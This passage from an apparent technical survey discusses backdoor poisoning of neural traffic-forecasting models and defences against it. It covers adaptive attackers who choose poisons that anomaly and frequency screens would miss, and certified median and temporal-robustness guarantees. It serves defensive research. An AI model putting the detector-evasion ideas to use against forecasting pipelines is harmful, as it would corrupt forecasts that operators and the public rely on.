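| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.964 | 0.105 | 0.294 | +1.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.961 | 0.128 | 0.390 | +5.9% |

The tampering brought back only a small part of the backdoor. The attacker had to alter extra channels, and the largest echo also made ordinary forecasts noticeably worse.

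### Adaptive tests of anomaly and frequency screens

USAD and GDN already performed close to chance against BackTime and BadTime, so there is little need to test anomaly detectors against an adaptive attacker. Both attacks keep their changes small, but neither seems to target these two detectors specifically. An attacker who knew the detector and its threshold could score each candidate poison and keep only those the detector would miss, so there is little reason to expect the detectors to do better in an adaptive test.

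Researchers have tested frequency screens against adaptive attackers, but only on images. No one seems to have tested them on poisoned forecasting data, even against an attack that doesn't adapt. FreqBack's low-frequency triggers suggest that an attacker could easily avoid a screen that checks only high frequencies.

SafeTime has been tested against adaptive attacks more thoroughly than the other methods, which is partly why its failures are better documented. A method with no reported failures may not have been seriously tested.

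### Certified guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can move a prediction past a chosen limit. The proof covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, so the defender does not have to guess how clever the attacker will be. No published certificate seems to cover poisoned training data for neural forecasting models, but related methods exist for simpler problems.

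Hammoudeh and Lowd's method is for regression, where a model predicts a number. It divides the training samples into T separate groups, trains one model on each and uses the median of their predictions. Changing one sample can affect only one model. If T is odd and V of the models predict at most some limit, the median stays within the limit as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

R = V − (T + 1)/2

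training samples.

Suppose five models forecast 98, 101, 103, 104 and 118 vehicles, and the limit is 110. Four forecasts are within the limit, so R = 4 − 3 = 1. If the attacker corrupts one model, the median is at most 104, but if they corrupt two, it can rise to 118.

Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when the attacker changed 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when the attacker changed 4%. They made no assumptions about the data's distribution, and their guarantees hold even if the attacker knows everything about the method.

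Forecasting data is harder to protect this way because the windows overlap. A single 11-step BackTime event touches 34 windows, which a random split could spread across as many as 34 models. Dividing the series into consecutive blocks of time avoids most of this spread, but there are still too many events. The training part of PEMS03 has about 15,700 windows, which allows about 470 events at the usual 3% rate. If every event fell in a different block, the defender would need at least 941 blocks for most blocks to be clean. Each block would be about 17 steps long, too short for even one 24-step window. At a 1% rate, the blocks could be about 50 steps long, but each would contain only 27 windows, far too few to train a good forecaster.

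*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attack's timing instead of the number of altered samples. It measures the attack's duration and earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection the attack began. If an attacker poisons data from the start of October to the end of November and collection ends at the end of December, the duration is two months and the earliness is three.

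One defence trains a new classifier in each period on the last n periods of data, and the latest k classifiers vote. An attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 of the classifiers, no matter how many samples the attacker changes. With monthly classifiers that each use one month of data, a two-month attack can affect at most two votes.

The same idea should work for forecasting if the defender replaces the vote with a median, although nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose a defender trains 25 forecasters on separate months, with no window spanning two months, and 20 of them predict at most 110 vehicles. By the formula above, R is 20 − 13 = 7, so an attacker who poisoned up to seven of the months could not push the median above 110. The forecasts would probably be less accurate than a single model's, since each forecaster would see only one month of the year. The guarantee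 also covers only poisoned training data. If the live trigger also shifts the forecasts of clean models, the median will shift too.

Wang and Feizi's guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot directly set the date on a sample. It offers no protection against an attacker who rewrites a finished archive, as in the standard BackTime scenario, because that attacker can alter data from every month in a single day. Signing readings as they arrive would help enforce the assumption.

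If a forecaster keeps retraining on new data, the attacker may also be able to watch how the model responds and adjust the poison. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives certified limits on the harm such an attacker can do, but only for mean estimation and binary linear classifiers.
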